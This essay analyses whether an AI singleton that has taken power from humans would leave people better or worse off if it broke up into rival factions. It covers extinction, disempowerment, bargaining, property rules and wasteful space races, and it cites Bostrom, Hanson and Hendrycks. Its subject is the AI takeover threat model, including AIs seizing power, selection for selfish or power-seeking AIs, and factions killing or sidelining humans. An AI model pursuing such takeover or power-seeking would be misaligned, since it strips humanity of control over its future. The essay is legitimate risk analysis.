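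The best argument that several AIs would be safer than one applies better to a world in which separate developers build AIs with different goals and no singleton ever forms than to one in which a singleton breaks up. *The Polarity Problem* compares a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of being aligned with a large population in which 10% are aligned, and prefers the population because humans would have some advocates in it. If ten AIs each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 65%. But the factions of a broken singleton would not be independent, since they would all descend from an AI that had already taken power against human wishes. One of them might drift towards caring about humans, but selection among the copies would not favour that change.

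## Whether humans would be better or worse off after a breakup

A breakup can help people only if they are alive when it happens. If they aren't, it may still make the future better or worse by human standards, for instance if some of the AIs that follow are conscious and happy. Several arguments that a breakup would be good are about the value of the future and would hold even if every human were dead.

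### If humans are already extinct

If an AI kills everyone in the first few years of its rule, a breakup a century later comes too late to help anyone. A world of competing AIs might still be worth more than a world that one AI runs to a fixed plan, and the participant in online debates who gives continuing competition a probability of at least 30% thinks it would be. On the participant's estimate, a future controlled by AIs that keep competing and changing would be 10% as good, on average, as one in which humans stay in control, but better than one in which a single ruler makes paperclips forever. The competing AIs would come out of a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, so people could think of them as an alien species.

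If human control is worth 100 points and paperclips are worth 0, ending a paperclip maker's rule gains 10 points. With the same figures, breaking up a ruler that might be benign can be a loss. Suppose the ruler has a chance $q$ of being as good as human control and is otherwise worthless. Its rule is then worth $100q$ on average, which is more than the 10 points from a breakup whenever $q$ is above 10%.

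The 10% is a guess about a world in which competition never stopped, but the factions left by a breakup would start out with goals close to the singleton's. If two factions both want to make paperclips and fight only over which gets the credit, the universe fills with paperclips whichever wins. Humans would gain from the breakup only if drift or selection gave the factions better goals.

Beren Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that competition can produce such aims. He says kindness, friendship and anger at cheats all evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals that don't. He thinks this requires agents of roughly equal power that can gain from trade, deal with one another repeatedly and remember who cheated. The agents' computing power must also be limited, he says, because an agent that can't work out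 in every case whether theft would benefit it does better with a simple rule against stealing. He thinks many moral values are such rules. He acknowledges that AIs may be able to do the calculation every time, and that some may have goals too narrow to leave much room for trade.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways competition could remove what people value even as intelligence grows. In the first, uploaded human minds increasingly hand over their thinking to specialised modules, such as one for arithmetic and another for managing their lives, because minds that do everything themselves are less efficient. The result may be a rich economy full of intelligent systems, none of them conscious. In the second, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love and play have disappeared because they give no competitive advantage, and life consists of repetitive drudgery.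 Bostrom offers these scenarios to undermine the belief that we can rely on evolution to lead somewhere good, not as predictions.

Tivy holds something close to that belief. His Palladium essay suggests that the process that created humans and their values is itself good, and that war, death and politics are part of it because they prevent any singleton from overthrowing it. He expects friendship, play and honour to survive among AIs. Bostrom answers the general idea that winners deserve to win with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague's success would prove that the germs were fitter, but would not make the result good.

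Tivy's view is also little help in comparing a breakup with a singleton that lasts. If whatever survives is good, a singleton that survived would be good too. Tivy avoids this conclusion only because he thinks no singleton can last. His view is no comfort to living people, since he expects AGI to wipe them out if it works.

### If humans are alive but powerless

An AI ruler might let people live because it cares about them a little, finds them interesting or has no use for the land they occupy. These people would have no weapons or wealth that the ruler couldn't take. The hopeful idea is that if the ruler split into rival factions, they would compete for human support.

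It is hard to see why humans would be better off after a breakup. Human rulers have needed subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight, so subjects could put pressure on them by striking, fleeing or refusing to serve. Governments and companies have served people partly because they couldn't operate without them. If AIs do all the work, people lose this leverage, and splitting one AI into ten doesn't restore it. A faction at war needs chips, energy and weapons, and people who have none of these are at best a distraction to it. Some writers call a slow version of this loss gradual disempowerment, in which people hand work and decisions to AIs step by step until institutions no longer depend on people.

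In one scenario from online debates, people lose what they need to survive even though no AI wishes them harm. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy trade more and more with one another, until they can run without anything from outside their own network. As they expand, they use up farmland, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air. A critic of the scenario asked why AIs that truly worked for their owners wouldn't put as much effort into securing food as into building factories. That is a good objection when AIs have human owners, but they would not have them after an AI takeover.

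Factions might still spare people because they would give up little by doing so. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a faction with machines throughout the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and still have nearly all the sunlight. But soon after a takeover, most of the mines, power stations and chip factories would still be on Earth, and a faction that kept out of populated areas could lose the war to one that didn't. People would be safest if the breakup came after the AIs had moved most of their industry into space.

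Having several factions also makes it more likely both that at least one wants to protect people and that at least one wants to get rid of them. Which matters more depends on whether it is easier to kill people or to protect them. Killing is probably easier, because one engineered disease might be enough, while a protector has to stop every attack.

People could also die in a war that had nothing to do with them. AIs don't breathe or eat crops, so they would have little reason to avoid weapons that poison the air or block out the Sun. Bostrom warns that a general war for resources would waste effort on weapons and cause collateral damage, and that somebody might use a weapon that kills all intelligent life. An article in Nautilus argues more broadly, from evolutionary biology and the theory of international relations, that settling the universe could raise the chance of human annihilation.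 *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* finds this picture largely unpersuasive. It calls the picture Hobbesian, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would live in a state of war. Neither the article nor the paper is about factions of a fallen AI, which would begin much closer together than civilisations around different stars and so would have less warning of an attack.

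#### Property rules

Rival factions might prefer rules to constant fighting. If they agreed to respect one another's property, the rules might cover humans too, since a faction that robbed humans would show the others that it was willing to break the rules.

However, a rule against theft protects only those who own something. A takeover would probably have stripped people of most of their property, and the factions would be dividing up what their former ruler had seized. The factions could also write rules that applied only to AIs, as human law protects a farmer's cattle from thieves without giving the cattle any rights. If one faction then robbed humans, the others would learn nothing about how it would treat other AIs.

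Millidge's conditions suggest the same result. Factions of similar strength that deal with each other for centuries might well develop honesty and fairness among themselves. But people would be far weaker than any faction and have little to trade, so the factions would not be under the same pressure to treat them fairly.

A rule that explicitly protected people might get them only the minimum it required. In an online dialogue about AI governance, two participants discussed powerful AIs that each had to keep 100,000 conscious humans aboard a spaceship. One participant predicted that AIs competing for power would provide the least the rule allowed, because any resources they used on the passengers would be unavailable for the competition. Both thought the AIs could avoid this by jointly enforcing a shared standard, but they disagreed about how such an arrangement could come about.

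#### Selection for selfish factions

Hendrycks argues that competition among AIs favours those that are selfish towards humans, because an AI with weaker scruples has more options. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding AI can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. A breakup would bring back the competition that a singleton had suppressed, without the human customers and governments that restrain companies now.

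In the same debate, the more pessimistic participant later argued that the danger also exists inside each faction. On this view, any feature of a system that nothing holds in place will drift towards seeking power, because parts that seek power tend to get more of it. Without a singleton, disaster would come eventually, and how hard it is for one AI to wreck the world would affect only how soon.

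This is the same argument from internal selection, with human survival at stake instead of the ruler's. The obvious defence is still to reset and test the copies. But a faction with rivals would be under more pressure than a singleton to skimp on the tests, and it could easily neglect to test whether its copies still cared about a powerless species.

### If humans still hold some power

People would have much better prospects if the AI broke up early, while people still controlled armies, power stations or chip factories, because the factions would then have a reason to bargain with them.

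Even a small amount of power could be worth a lot to humans. Suppose two factions have 50 units of strength each, humans have 1, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total strength. With human help, a faction's chance rises from 50% to 51 in 101, or about 50.5%. If the prize is all the Sun's energy, half a percent of that energy is about ten million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A faction could therefore give people a great deal in return for their help and still gain from the deal.

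If the factions are unequal, human help benefits the weaker one more. With strengths of 90 and 10, it raises the stronger faction's chance by about 0.1 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 0.9. The weaker faction, which is more likely to lose, will therefore usually make the best offer.

The winner also has to keep its promise after it no longer needs its ally. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and control their motives. Some agents that care about more than growth could then make a deal with the coalition that goes on to win, and be safe for good. This is humans' best hope in a war among AI factions, but they would need to check that the commitment was real, and might have to rely on one AI's account of another's mind to do so. A faction might also find it easier to seize a chip factory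 than to ally with its owners.

Humans in such an alliance would lose bargaining power over time, because the factions would need the humans' factories and robots less as they built their own. People would therefore do best to insist on getting something early that the AIs couldn't take back. Control of weapons or of the supply of computing hardware would be worth more than a promise of future income.

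#### Surviving on a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. The first kind may take the second's resources until the second dies out, or the second may survive, perhaps with no fall in numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. For example, if humans own 10% of all wealth after a breakup, and their wealth grows by 2% a year while the AIs' grows by 10%, then after 50 years humans will be 2.7 times as rich but will own only about 0.25% of the total.

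People might be quite happy with that, as long as the property rules held. Bostrom doubts the rules would hold, because more productive agents could rob the others outright or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. He also thinks the second kind of defeat would be a disaster even without theft, because the fastest-growing agents would use up the unclaimed resources of space that others could have put to better use.

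Whether a weak community can hold out depends partly on military technology. One of Assadi's three ways to escape competitive pressure is a strong advantage for defenders, which lets local authorities make choices without fear of being conquered by more efficient neighbours. He thinks the spread of farming shows what can happen without that advantage. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people on the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. A human community next to an AI faction might similarly survive only by letting AIs make its important decisions, which would mean giving up most of the independence it was trying to protect.

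### What the ruler wanted

The singleton's aims determine what people could lose from a breakup. Even an AI that took over against people's wishes may treat them well afterwards.

A breakup could help people most if the ruling AI is hostile. If it has kept people alive to mistreat them, almost any change is an improvement, and some of its factions may lose interest in doing so. If it wants people dead, a civil war could save those it has not yet killed.

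An end to hostile rule would also mean that no single set of goals was permanently in force, which is the most general reason to welcome a breakup. But competition can also produce lasting outcomes. Assadi notes that if technology stops advancing, the practices that give an advantage may stay the same indefinitely, and so may the groups that follow them. Competition can also change what the competitors value, so if they later get a chance to stop competing and choose their future, they will choose according to their new values. A breakup would reopen the question of how the world should be run, but people would have a say only if they had some power.

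Under an indifferent ruler, whether a breakup helps people depends largely on why they are still alive. If the ruler has finished expanding and left them an island or planet it doesn't need, a breakup puts them in the middle of a war from which they can gain little. If they are alive only because the ruler's mines and factories have not reached them yet, a war that delays the expansion may give them a few more years, or time to find allies.

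#### Losing a benign order

The case against a breakup is strongest when the ruler is benign. Bostrom argues that if evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, there are two ways to stop it. One is to prevent harmful types of agent from ever arising. He doubts this would work, since agents can become harmful as they learn and grow, even when copying is perfect, and some people already have the wrong preferences. The other is to change which types succeed, for example by taxing minds that outsource everything and subsidising those that still enjoy their lives.

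He argues that only a singleton could keep such a policy going, because a local power that did so would fall behind. Suppose two powers begin equal, and one grows by 20% a year while the other spends some of its income on making life worth living and grows by 19%. After 500 years, the second would own 1.5% of the total. It might also foresee this and drop the policy long before it lost any territory. By the same reasoning, factions that inherited a benign ruler's values might have to give them up to compete.

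Factions whose values were stable could avoid this by competing first and pursuing their real aims later. The disadvantage could be very small for self-replicating probes. One estimate is that instructions to create happy lives at the end of the journey would slow a probe by about one part in a trillion, because it already has to carry so much other data and equipment. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without them. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, so faster rivals couldn't extend their lead forever. But this strategy would not protect people who needed help before the competition ended.

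The race could waste much of what the factions were competing for. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who spread from star to star by sending out seeds to found new colonies. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, that each colony acts independently, and that colonists' values vary enough for selection to act on them. Selection then fills the frontier with colonists who value staying there above everything else. On average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up with the front instead of building lasting civilisations.

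A simple contest shows how waste grows with the number of factions. Suppose $n$ factions share one galaxy equally and compete for a second. Each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort, and effort uses up resources from the first. The best effort for each faction, given that the others reason in the same way, is

$$c = \frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

of a galaxy. Two factions spend a quarter of a galaxy each, so one and a half of the two galaxies remain. Ten factions spend 0.09 each, and only 1.1 galaxies remain. A singleton could take the second galaxy without a contest and keep almost everything.

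The true loss might be far smaller. Hanson doesn't estimate what share of all resources the race would destroy, and his model leaves large amounts unused. Using more resources to gain speed also brings rapidly diminishing returns. Travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy as travelling at 99%, and saves nine million years on a journey of a billion light years. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% takes another 3.3 times as much and saves less than one million years. *Space races* adds that Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. Colonists who travelled long distances in one go would pass through far fewer generations.

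Waste of this kind is bad only if somebody would have used the resources well. People lose nothing if the factions of a paperclip-making AI burn half a galaxy in a race, but if they break up a singleton that would have filled that galaxy with happy lives, the loss could be greater than any in Earth's history. The loss also depends on when the breakup comes, because there is no race if the singleton has already settled everything within reach. Hanson (2008) writes that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

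After a breakup, the factions might try to rebuild a central authority. Hendrycks lists an "AI Leviathan" among the institutions that could counteract selection for selfish AIs. The name recalls the sovereign in Hobbes's book, who is strong enough to keep the peace. Such an authority would have to control factions that had just escaped from a singleton, and if it were strong enough to do that, it would be close to a singleton itself. Selection could then act among its own members, and people would again depend on whether it happened to care about them.

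Bostrom does not favour every singleton, and warns that creating one could increase the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent. Assadi also thinks that unchecked competition may permanently ruin humanity's prospects, but that trying to stop it could create serious risks. He leaves open how good or bad a future that nobody chose would be. If an AI ruled, humanity would have chosen its future only if humans had picked the AI's goals. For people without power, a breakup would replace a future chosen by the AI with one that perhaps nobody chose.

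### The cases compared

The table compares a breakup with the same ruler staying in power. Where humanity is extinct, the table shows how a breakup would affect the value of the future, and "benign" means that the ruler wants other conscious minds to flourish.

| Humanity | Ruler's aims | Likely effect of a breakup | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | Hostile or indifferent | Slightly better, or no change | Whether the factions develop better aims than the ruler's |
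| Extinct | Benign | Worse | Whether the factions keep the ruler's values while they compete |
| Alive, no power | Hostile | Better | Whether people survive the war, and whether the factions remain hostile |
| Alive, no power | Indifferent | Worse if people were safe, better if the ruler was about to displace them | Where the factions fight, and whether they still need the Earth |
| Alive, no power | Benign | Much worse | Whether a faction that cares about people is strong enough to protect them |
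| Some power | Hostile | Much better | Whether the factions need what people control |
| Some power | Indifferent | Better if it comes early | Whether the factions can make promises that bind them after the war |
| Some power | Benign | Probably worse | Whether people and factions can agree on a new order, or defenders have the advantage |
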